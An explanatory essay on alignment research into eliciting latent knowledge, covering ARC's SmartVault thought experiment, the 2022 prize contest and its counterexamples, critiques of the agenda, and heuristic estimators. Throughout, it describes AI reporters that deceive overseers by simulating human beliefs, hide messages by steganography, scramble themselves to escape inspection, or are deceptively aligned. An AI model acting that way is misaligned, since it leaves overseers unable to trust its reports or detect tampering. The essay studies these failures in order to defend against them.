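# Assessing progress on eliciting latent knowledge since 2021

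## What eliciting latent knowledge means and what would count as solving it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to answer truthfully about things it knows but its overseers cannot verify. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that try to do what people want. The knowledge is "latent" because it is inside a trained model and need not appear in its outputs. For example, a system that predicts what a camera will record may have to infer a lot about events off camera to predict accurately, but its training never rewards it for reporting those events.

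Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 as a non-profit for theoretical research on alignment. That December, its notice *ARC is hiring!* listed two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. They were looking for alignment strategies that would keep working however far machine learning scaled up and however the models worked inside. The same month, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem under that name in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and called it central to alignment.

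### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately simple scenario. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond, and it has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so an AI operates it. The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure tries action sequences until it finds one whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

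The weakness is that people rate only what the video shows. The footage shows a diamond on its pedestal whether an action sequence keeps the thief out, lets the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera. Once the sequences are too intricate for a person to follow, the ratings cannot distinguish these outcomes, and a search for high ratings may well select a sequence that leaves a fake in place. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated planner could defeat those too, and they thought it dangerous to need extra sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

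Yet the predictor got the video right. If it predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond because a thief would tamper with the feed, then some part of its computation must account for the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" about it. To get at this knowledge, the designers attach a *reporter*, a component trained to answer questions in ordinary language using the predictor's internal state. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

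Training could produce two quite different reporters. The desired one is a *direct translator*, which answers questions using the predictor's own representation of the world. To report where the diamond is, it finds the part of the predictor's internal state that represents the diamond's location and puts that into words. The undesired one is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

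### Why training rewards both reporters equally

Training needs examples with correct answers, which people have to supply. Suppose the designers collect only cases that a person can judge with confidence, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault, since its attempts at tampering are obvious to anyone watching. People answer the question for each case. The designers then train the reporter to match those answers by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. They hope that a reporter that is right on easy cases will stay right on hard ones.

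Here is how the two reporters fare on the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Case | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault locks the thief out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief knocks the camera aside and leaves with the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and alters the feed in a way no person could detect | No reliable label, so not in the training set | No | Yes |

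Symbols make it easier to explain why the first two rows match. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state in some case, *v* the predicted video and *a* the actions. The direct translator outputs T(*z*). The human simulator outputs H(*v*, *a*), which is what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The training label is also H(*v*, *a*), because a person wrote it after looking at the same video and actions. In every case simple enough for the training set, T(*z*) = H(*v*, *a*), so the two reporters have exactly the same training error (the *loss*), and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them.

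Labelling errors make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and scores perfectly, while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this complication aside because they saw several plausible ways to keep errors out of the labels and thought the problem was hard enough without them.

Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know which reporter gradient descent would find. They thought it plausible at first sight that this simple training would work, since the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But they objected that nothing in the set-up guarantees it. If training produces the human simulator, the search will again favour whatever fools a person, and the reporter will reassure that person by answering "yes". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK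 And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the same problem with a chatbot, where training on questions for which the questioner's belief is true rewards telling the truth and repeating that belief equally.

### When the model's concepts are not ours

The direct translator would be easy to build in some cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator would then loop over the points, find the diamond, and check which of the person's categories that point falls under.

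The problem gets harder the more the model's concepts differ from people's. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described a model that represents the world as atoms bouncing around, while people think about cats and dogs. Such a model can find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, because atoms are among its own concepts. It can also hold a conversation about cats, since it predicts pictures of cats and people saying "that's a cat". But it may have no ready-made connection between its atoms and actual cats. In that case, the easy way for it to answer a question about cats is to predict when a person would say there is one, which is what the human simulator does.

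Christiano and colleagues expected the mismatch to be less clean than atoms against animals. They also imagined a model that forecasts society from principles about memes without representing any individual's beliefs, but they worried most about messy differences that a person would not recognise as abstractions at all. They pointed to the large language models of the day, in which researchers could make out some structures but much remained unintelligible. They called the part of ELK that involves finding the correspondence between the two sets of concepts *ontology identification*, and credited researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, with raising it years earlier. They could not tell how large a part it is, and put it at anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty. They guessed that much of the rest lay with models that run their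 own learning or goal-directed search internally.

They admit in a footnote that they could not say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. They argued that one can still build test cases in which the right translation is clear, and that a method that fails in those cases has failed whatever the general answer may be.

### Questions with plain answers

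The Alignment Research Center (ARC) narrowed the task to avoid philosophical disputes. When it announced prizes for proposed strategies in early 2022, it said the aim was honest answers to "straightforward" questions, "where the right answer is unambiguous and known by the model". An answer therefore counts against a method only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. For example, whether the diamond is still there is a fair question if a thief has swapped it for a fake, but not if the thief has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because people would disagree about the answer.

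Another of their examples shows when a reporter passes and when it fails. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", but tiny machines in his brain caused his answer. A reporter that attributes the answer to chance passes, because people have no richer explanation of such choices. In a second case, Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced Bob's memory makes him say "Paris". A reporter that says Bob learned it in school fails, because people do have an explanation of how Bob knows the capital, and here that explanation is false.

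None of this work formally defines "knows". Christiano and colleagues instead listed signs that a model knows a fact. For instance, the model's computation might contain a feature that reliably tracks the fact, and that feature might be what lowers the model's loss. They did not expect a formal definition until someone had solved the problem, so until then people would have to judge whether a model knows something. They thought this was acceptable because every approach known in 2021 failed in cases that nobody would dispute.

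The case that such plain questions are enough for safety is more speculative. The idea is that people need only judge whether they will be alive, well and free to think tomorrow. They can leave harder questions about the far future to their later selves, who can do the same in turn. This works only if AI systems can keep people safe using fairly few resources while pursuing complicated plans, and if people reason sensibly along the way. Christiano and colleagues stated both as assumptions, without arguing for them at length.

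### The game of builder and breaker

In Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, the method appears as an alternation between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The ELK version is a game for two roles, which one person can play alone:

1. A builder proposes a training strategy.
2. A breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
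3. The builder says what the good reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself or something known about the world.

If the story survives, the builder has to drop the strategy and start again, however unlikely the story may be. The baseline, training on easy questions, failed this way in the first round. The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break, which is then ready for experiments, or with a test case that breaks every strategy and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible. Christiano counted the second ending as a kind of victory too, since it would show where the fundamental difficulty lies.

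Breakers' counterexamples sometimes fail. Christiano once considered a model that simulates the physical world in full detail, but realized this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. The objection did not rule out a milder version, in which the model is merely lower-level or more alien than human thinking, so the problem remained.

ARC had several reasons for preferring theory to experiments on the models of 2021. Those models were too weak to show the problem in its serious form, where a system understands things that no available human can check. A technique that works on human-level AI might also fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. And a researcher can rule out many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Christiano still wanted applied work to go on in parallel, and expected it to cost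 far more than the theory even if the theory succeeded.

The obvious objection is that no real neural network is a simple Bayes net or physics simulator. Christiano replied that powerful models will probably contain pieces of reasoning like these among much else, and that he had seen no alignment scheme that worked *because* a model was complicated. This is a fair reason to study simple cases, but a weaker reason to discard whatever fails in them. A technique could succeed on every network anyone ever trains, thanks to some regularity in how networks learn, and still be ruled out under the rules of the game. ARC accepted this drawback so that it would not have to bet on such regularities. The game also relies on the researchers' own sense of what is "plausible", where mathematics would rely on proof, and Christiano named the imprecision of the problem as a large reason for doubt.

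### What a solution must do, and at what cost

The nearest thing to a specification is an appendix by Christiano and colleagues. It begins with an "unaligned benchmark": a model architecture, a loss to minimise and a procedure for minimising it, with no concern for honesty. A solution supplies a modified architecture that can also answer questions, and a way to train it using a similar amount of computation. The trained system has to satisfy three conditions:

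- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it anything, it does the original task about as well.
- When someone asks it a question, it never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer.

The terms "similar" and "about" are not quantified. Elsewhere, Christiano and colleagues asked for only a small amount of extra computation, ideally an amount that grows more slowly than the computation the benchmark itself requires.

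This demand rules out many approaches. For example, AI assistants might teach people everything the predictor has learned, so that people could judge its plans for themselves. But a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more training than one that only predicts the fold. ARC insisted that honesty add little overhead because it feared that someone would deploy an unaligned system if honesty made AI much slower or weaker. Christiano acknowledged in the interview that other researchers disagreed and expected people to accept somewhat slower or less capable systems for the sake of safety. If they are right, some methods that ARC counts as failures would be good enough.

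Even a full solution would leave other problems unsolved. Christiano and colleagues hoped to combine it with other unfinished ideas to produce a training signal that would be safe for an AI to maximise. An AI trained on that signal could still be deceptively aligned, behaving well in training because doing so serves some other goal. They thought the same techniques would probably help with deceptive alignment, since it is also a problem of preferring an honest model over another with the same loss.

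### What ARC expected, and by when

ARC's hiring notice attached no date or odds to any of this, but Christiano and his co-authors gave several elsewhere in 2021.

| Where | Expectation | By when |
|---|---|---|
| *My research methodology* | 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of serious failure | No date |
| *My research methodology* | About 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are forthcoming | No date |
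| Interview with Filan, published 2 December | About 50% chance that a "nice algorithm" could make something like deep learning safe | No date |
| Christiano and colleagues, December | Christiano's own odds: 50% that ELK is solvable in the worst case | No date |
| Christiano and colleagues, December | Christiano's own odds: 25% for major progress that qualitatively changes the picture | Within a year |
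| Christiano and colleagues, December | Optimism about "significant progress" towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard | End of 2022 |

Nobody predicted when ELK would be completely solved. The 50% estimate for worst-case ELK is for whether a solution exists, which is a weaker claim than that ARC would find one. The two expectations for 2022, optimism about "significant" progress and a one-in-four chance of "major" progress, are consistent only if "significant" means much less than "major", and neither term came with a test.

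Christiano said his odds rested on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The most substantial was that people working in mathematics and theoretical computer science, he thought, surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to see clearly why they cannot. But most problems in those fields are stated exactly, unlike ELK. Progress on ELK itself also gave him confidence. He and his colleagues had first taken the core of the problem to be finding any loss that favours the direct translator, and by December 2021 several of their ideas seemed to do that in the simplest cases. They were no longer sure that a fundamental difficulty lay behind the technical ones. They expected rapid incremental progress, and thought that if they did get stuck, it would be on something very different from the problems they were then working on.

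Christiano also told Filan that if the research was not making progress, he would "pretty much know" by the end of 2022 and could wind down the theoretical work. He hoped for big wins well before then.

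## December 2021 to 2022: the first proposals, the prize contest and the first objections

Christiano and colleagues first tried to defeat the human simulator with better training data. They imagined a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool a second person watching the video, and then labels the case. The operator knows that the plan exploits one software flaw out of a hundred. The watcher may never think of that flaw, so a reporter that imitates the watcher gets the label wrong. A reporter that imitates a watcher who checks all hundred flaws gets it right, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but teaching everything might take too many resources. Christiano and colleagues also considered having the operator adopt whichever beliefs best predict the video. But those beliefs might not include diamonds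 at all, and then the operator could not label anything about diamonds.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that they needed a *regulariser*, an extra penalty in training that depends on how the reporter works internally. Training then minimises L + R, where L is the error on the labelled cases and R is the penalty. Both reporters have the same L if the labels contain no errors, so training should produce whichever has the smaller R. They tried several penalties, and in early 2022 ARC ran a prize contest that brought in many more.

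### Penalising complex or slow reporters

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, even to answer a single question, while the direct translator only needs a way to find each human concept inside the predictor. The translator may well be simpler, in which case a penalty on complexity would select it. Designers could increase the difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are.

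A complexity penalty fails when the predictor is large. Let *c* be the complexity of the human simulator, which depends only on people, and *d*(*n*) the complexity of the direct translator when the predictor has *n* variables. The penalty works as long as *d*(*n*) is less than *c*, but there is no obvious upper limit on *d*(*n*). Suppose the reporter has to count the people in a room, and the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields. The direct translator gets more complex at each step. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the example is not realistic and that physics has only finite complexity, but they expected other mismatches to have the same effect. They thought essentially every complexity penalty would fail this way. The failure does look fundamental under the worst-case rules, but it doesn't show how complex the direct translator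 would be for a network that someone has actually trained.

A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat, although it at first seems to have the same weakness. The direct translator could be slow, because a predictor might have 10<sup>13</sup> variables and even a brief look at many of them takes a lot of computation. But the human simulator's running time can grow too, because it has to work out what is going on from the video, which can be arbitrarily hard, while the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

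The counterexample is that the training questions may not be hard enough for this advantage to matter. Difficulty alone doesn't help if neither reporter can answer, as with a question about an encrypted message. The designers would need questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues had no such dataset, but they could not rule one out, and they said this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set out the contest rules, also acknowledged that an entrant might find a trick for generating hard questions.

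A third penalty relied on the fact that a direct translator works with only one predictor. If the designers swap in a different predictor, the translator's answers become gibberish, whereas a human simulator still works because it needs only the video and the actions. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to, then simulating a human if the predictor is the expected one and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check is simple if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of countless atoms obeying a few simple laws does. The researchers still saw significant promise in the idea when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they took to be the typical case.

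### Penalising dependence on what people would believe

The predictor computes its video last and may compute that a thief takes the diamond well before then, so a reporter that cannot answer without the finished video is suspicious. This suggests penalising the reporter for the amount of the predictor's computation it relies on. The designers also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, or it could redo everything from the raw inputs. If a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that rips after he has gone, the direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator cannot give that answer until the predictor has computed the rip.

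Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample to this with a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will notice, and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Just after the tampering, it is clear that no person will believe he stole the diamond, but not yet whether he will. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may favour it.

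Several contest entries tried to get around this. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, some limited how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses which values to read, a version of the careful thief again defeats the limit. If the designers choose them in advance, even an honest reporter may be unable to answer, because a predictor that keeps a list of facts could store the relevant fact anywhere. Other entries gave each reporter a random selection of values. But if simulating a human requires reading far fewer values than translating does, nearly every selection that allows honest answers also allows human simulation.

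Other entries proposed looking directly for the human simulator's knowledge of people. For example, the designers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal state, and penalise the reporter if the second model succeeds. ARC's counterexample was a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers but whose internal state is no help to any other model. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it, and much weaker scrambling would be enough here. If human simulation needs much less computation than translation, so does scrambled human simulation. This counterexample looks more fundamental than the careful thief, because it applies to almost any inspection for traces of human modelling, and because the penalty itself rewards scrambling.

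### Making the reporter useful to another system

The human simulator gives the same answers in any two cases that look the same to a person, so some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

The most popular idea among the prize-winning entries was to reward *useful* variation. The Alignment Research Center listed 16 people or teams under it, compared with six for the next most popular idea. In the usual version, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. In other versions, the second AI predicts future observations, tampers with sensors or defends them. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar made the predictor itself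 rely on the reporter's output, so that a human simulator would throw away information the predictor needs.

The simplest way to cheat is steganography, hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. A reporter can pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions on which people have no firm opinion. ARC thought these channels were essentially always available, and gave only an honourable mention to entries that failed this way.

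Better entries closed these channels by allowing only a few possible answers to each question and requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC then described a reporter that hides its message in the choice between complete, consistent stories. For instance, it could encode the message in its answers about events on the far side of the moon, because nothing in the vault constrains them. Designers can avoid questions about the moon, but wherever tampering is possible, the video also fails to settle many nearer facts, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter would then answer the question about tampering in whatever way best encodes the message.

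ARC did not know whether a reporter could do this in general with a feasible amount of computation. It called the counterexample a substantive additional pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to the entries it could counter only by making one. This counterexample is therefore less secure than the scrambled simulator. A version in which the reporter has to be useful to *people* fails for a simpler reason. People make their best predictions from a description of a world that works the way they expect, and the human simulator provides that description.

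### Demanding consistent answers

Comparing a reporter's answers can expose a human simulator that a person might miss when looking at one answer at a time. Christiano and colleagues imagined two nearly identical cases, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. If a reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it is probably reporting what people can see.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed a penalty on reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. Suppose a thief puts up a false screen faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, and so on, until the tenth screen goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator's answers barely change across these attempts, but the human simulator says "no diamond" nine times and then switches on the tenth, even though that attempt is almost the same as the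 ninth.

To use this, the designers would have to judge from the predictor's internal state which cases are close together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting the word "not" into a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning. In that case, the direct translator is the one whose answers jump. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided such problems.

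Abram Demski proposed a different check, which alters the predictor's state just enough to change the reporter's answer to one question, reruns the later steps of the prediction, and has a person judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that monitors one part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats the altered values as a coded description of the hypothetical case and simulates what a person would say about that case.

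Christiano and colleagues argued against consistency checks in general because a reporter can learn to look consistent instead of being honest. They suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. But cheating may not always be easy. They called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some check would give honest reporters a large advantage.

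Most of the counterexamples in all four families assume that human simulation is much simpler or faster than direct translation. The contest rules allowed this difference to be arbitrarily large. But by a "human", the Alignment Research Center (ARC) meant a person with AI assistants, who had helped to train better assistants, and so on to the limit. When ARC discussed the entries, it conceded that simulating this stronger human might be too slow or too complex, or might even give the correct answer to every question. To use that possibility, an entrant would have needed a new argument for why such a simulator is complex and why the training data would reveal it.

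### What the contest paid for

Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published counterexamples to approaches from four outside people, including Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. The contest rules included $11,000 in retroactive prizes for existing proposals. ARC offered $5,000 for any strategy that handled every counterexample described so far, even if ARC could find a new one. An entry could win $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and it was either sufficiently promising or ARC needed a new idea to find a counterexample.

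The first round covered 30 proposals that 25 people had submitted before 14 January 2022. *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), announced $70,000 in awards to eight of those people. Holden Karnofsky would have won another $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. By the end of the contest in February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

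ARC did not accept any entry as a solution. It published a counterexample to each main family of proposals, and these families covered about 90% of the submissions. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which under the contest's rules means that no entry was both new to ARC and promising or original enough to earn it. ARC said that some perspectives, tricks and counterexamples were new to it, but that most entries explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how similar the entries would be.

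That similarity could mean that ARC had already found most of the natural ideas, or the entrants could have written similar proposals just because they had all read the same report, with the same two reporters and the same list of counterexamples. The prizes are also a poor measure of progress towards a solution, because an entry only had to make ARC come up with a new counterexample to win one.

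The contest improved understanding of how proposals can fail. It identified specific dangers to check for in later proposals, such as scrambled simulators and messages hidden in consistent stories. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues had said that if ELK had a fundamental difficulty, nobody had yet produced a counterexample that captured it cleanly, and that finding one would be major progress. The contest added more separate counterexamples, but none that captured such a difficulty. It also had the more modest aim of helping people understand the problem well enough to contribute. Karnofsky, who had never read a machine learning textbook through and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in total, thought the contest existed mostly to find potential recruits for ARC.

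### Objections to the target

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to a wide range of new tasks but its alignment does not. He thought most alignment research, including ELK, did not address this. He presented the case for ELK through an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand it. He also warned that he was probably misrepresenting the plans he discussed.

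Soares made three points against ELK:

- The AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as people's technological knowledge accumulated in their culture and not in their genes. Designers might then be unable to train away bad behaviour quickly even if the reporter exposed it.
- The AI's concepts might suddenly become unintelligible to the reporter. He compared this to someone who scans mammals' brains throughout evolution and understands their vision well, and then finds the tools inadequate once one species takes up abstract mathematics.
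- If the reporter does keep up, it probably has to be very capable itself, and then the designers have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn.

He concluded that the plan was mostly "assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

Christiano replied in the comments with a list of other ways an AI might gain abilities, including an internal search, a kind of natural selection among its own patterns of thought, and deliberate choices about how to think. He agreed that some of these pose real problems, but he saw none that ruled ELK out. For instance, aligning an internal search seemed to him very similar to aligning gradient descent. He also said the aim was to start with a good reporter and find another good one after each small step of training, and he rejected the picture of the reporter as a separate AI trying to decode an alien mind. His main complaint was that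 Soares was too vague, and he wanted to hear what the AI might be computing that no reporter could follow.

ARC's contest results contain a concrete version of this problem. Three prize-winning entries proposed training reporters for a sequence of gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that small updates would keep an honest reporter honest. ARC answered that a predictor could acquire a completely different way of making predictions and at first give it very little weight. The direct translator would then need a whole new part at once, and a human simulator for that part may be easier to learn. A reporter could therefore become dishonest during ordinary gradient descent, without any sharp left turn. This shows that ARC did not yet know how to do the step-by-step updating that Christiano described, though it does not show that Soares is right about sudden jumps in ability.

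Another ARC researcher replied that ELK was meant to help produce a safe training signal, whereas the sharp left turn is more about whether an AI trained on such a signal adopts the signal's goal. The correction is fair, but it also confirms that ELK was not designed to solve the problem Soares considered hardest.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, questioned ARC's method in the same discussion. ARC works on difficulties that it can describe concretely, and Wentworth thought that finding the right concrete description may itself be the hard part. He preferred to look for obstacles that recur across many strategies, and to mostly ignore plans that do not address them, even if nobody can yet state the obstacles precisely. He also worried that ARC's method would miss dangers that nobody had thought of. Christiano answered that "concrete" did not mean "formal", and that giving examples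 and saying where a plan would fail was enough. He saw no pattern of failures that pointed to a sharp left turn, because the plans he knew of failed for more basic reasons.

Wentworth's own research offers another reason to doubt the worst case. According to Soares, Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format that depends more on the world than on the mind using them. If so, an AI's concepts might be much closer to ours than ARC's counterexamples assume. Soares doubted this too, but said that Wentworth was at least trying to attack the real problem.

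Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, criticised designs in which an AI searches for plans that an evaluator rates highly. Such a search rewards the AI for finding plans that fool the evaluator, and he was fairly sure that nobody would build an evaluator that could withstand it. He thought this difficulty came from the design, not from alignment itself. The SmartVault is one such design, and his criticism also covered some forms of indirect normativity, the approach ARC hoped to use to score possible futures once it had solved ELK.

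Christiano and colleagues had considered not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results, but worried that such systems might work so well that someone would deploy one despite the risk. This worry is a good reason to want a solution, but it does not answer Turner's claim that a sufficiently strong search will defeat any evaluator.

### Objections to the bar

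Other critics accepted the problem but thought ARC's standard was too strict. One reader found it strange to drop a proposal after a single counterexample, and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how likely they were to work. Christiano and colleagues described two hopes common among people optimistic about alignment in practice. Some expected ELK to be easy, perhaps because training on simple questions would be enough. Others expected to rely on weaker AIs, whose work people can check, and have those AIs help solve the rest.

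Christiano and colleagues replied that theory would help with both hopes even if it never produced a worst-case solution. Experimenters would have a better idea of what to measure if they knew how a method could fail, and they would have a list of alternatives ready if the simple methods stopped working. Christiano and colleagues also thought the worst case might be easier than the practical problem, because they could work on simplified examples. The contest gives some support to the claim that theory would help, since it produced a list of possible failures, but less to the claim that the worst case might be easier, since simplified examples defeated every family of proposals that ARC described.

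ARC also ruled out forcing the predictor to use human concepts because, although this would remove the need to translate, it could make the predictions worse. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one commenter accepted that this might still work in practice if the predictions were only slightly worse and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous version, but said that ARC was not looking for that kind of solution.

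## Late 2022 to 2023: the turn to heuristic explanations

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly stopped looking for a penalty that would make training prefer an honest reporter. In the year after the ELK report, ARC moved almost entirely to the report's top candidate approach, which was to examine why a predictor's outputs are consistent. Christiano described the change on 25 November in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

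Earlier consistency checks compared a reporter's answers with each other, while the new approach examines the consistency of the predicted sensor readings. Several cameras may show matching views of a diamond in the vault because they all pick up light from the same real object, or because a thief has put up a fake and designed the views to match. A predictor that gets both cases right should therefore produce the same images through different computations. ARC hoped to detect this difference directly, without training a reporter on human answers.

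That requires explaining the normal route in terms of the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs. A proof would do, but Christiano didn't expect anyone to prove that a detailed physical simulation keeps diamonds where they are. He wanted a *heuristic explanation*, an argument that falls short of proof but is formal enough for an algorithm to use. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, published the same month, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked what rules such arguments should follow. The Alignment Research Center called this an open problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK.

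### The presumption of independence

The paper's central rule is to treat two events as independent by default. If we know how likely each one is but nothing about how they are related, we multiply their probabilities, and we revise the answer if someone later points out a connection.

Suppose someone tosses three fair coins. Event A is that the first two land heads, and event B is that the last two land heads. Each has probability 1/4, so the default estimate is:

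P(A and B) ≈ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

Then someone points out that both events depend on the middle coin. If it lands tails, neither event can happen. If it lands heads, each has probability 1/2. The two probabilities therefore move together, either up from 1/4 to 1/2 or down from 1/4 to 0. Their *covariance* is the average product of these two movements. It is (1/4)(1/4) half the time and (−1/4)(−1/4) the other half, which averages to 1/16. Adding this to the default gives:

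P(A and B) = 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8

This is exactly right, because both events happen only when all three coins land heads. Christiano and colleagues give a slightly larger example, a circuit of logic gates with three random input bits. Treating all the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 2/8, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

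Mathematicians use the same default on questions they cannot settle. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*. This grows without limit, so the heuristic answer is that there are infinitely many. The two events are not quite independent, because if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

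The default can also be completely wrong. Applied to *x* and *x* + 1, it predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, but one of the two numbers is always even. More subtly, it predicts that the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. A formula known centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem turns any solution into an infinite family of others, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one this way. Since there are no small solutions, the estimate drops from 1 to 0. So even a heuristic probability of 1 covers only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone has missed a connection.

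Christiano and colleagues credited the mathematician Terence Tao with stating this principle in almost the same form in 2012. They thought it applied widely. After sampling at random from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

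### What a heuristic estimator should do

A program that checks proofs takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity *X* and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess at *X* in light of those arguments:

Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ)

The estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments. In the coin example, a good estimator would return 1/16 by default and 1/8 once it receives the argument about the middle coin. It has to accept several arguments at once because no single argument settles a question the way a valid proof does.

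The definition alone is very permissive. Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint for *AB* is then 1/2, although 1/4 would be more sensible. The midpoints for *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) are also 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2, even though the four products must add up to 1.

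To rule out such estimators, they listed six properties that a good one should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of its estimates.
- If there is a proof that *X* is at least 0, some argument makes its estimate of *X* at least 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change its estimate.
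- If the arguments give no reason to think that *X* and *Y* are connected, its estimate of *XY* is the product of its estimates of *X* and *Y*.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they didn't claim that all six would be enough. Two of the properties were informal because nobody had defined an "irrelevant" argument or a "reason" to think two quantities are connected. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors.

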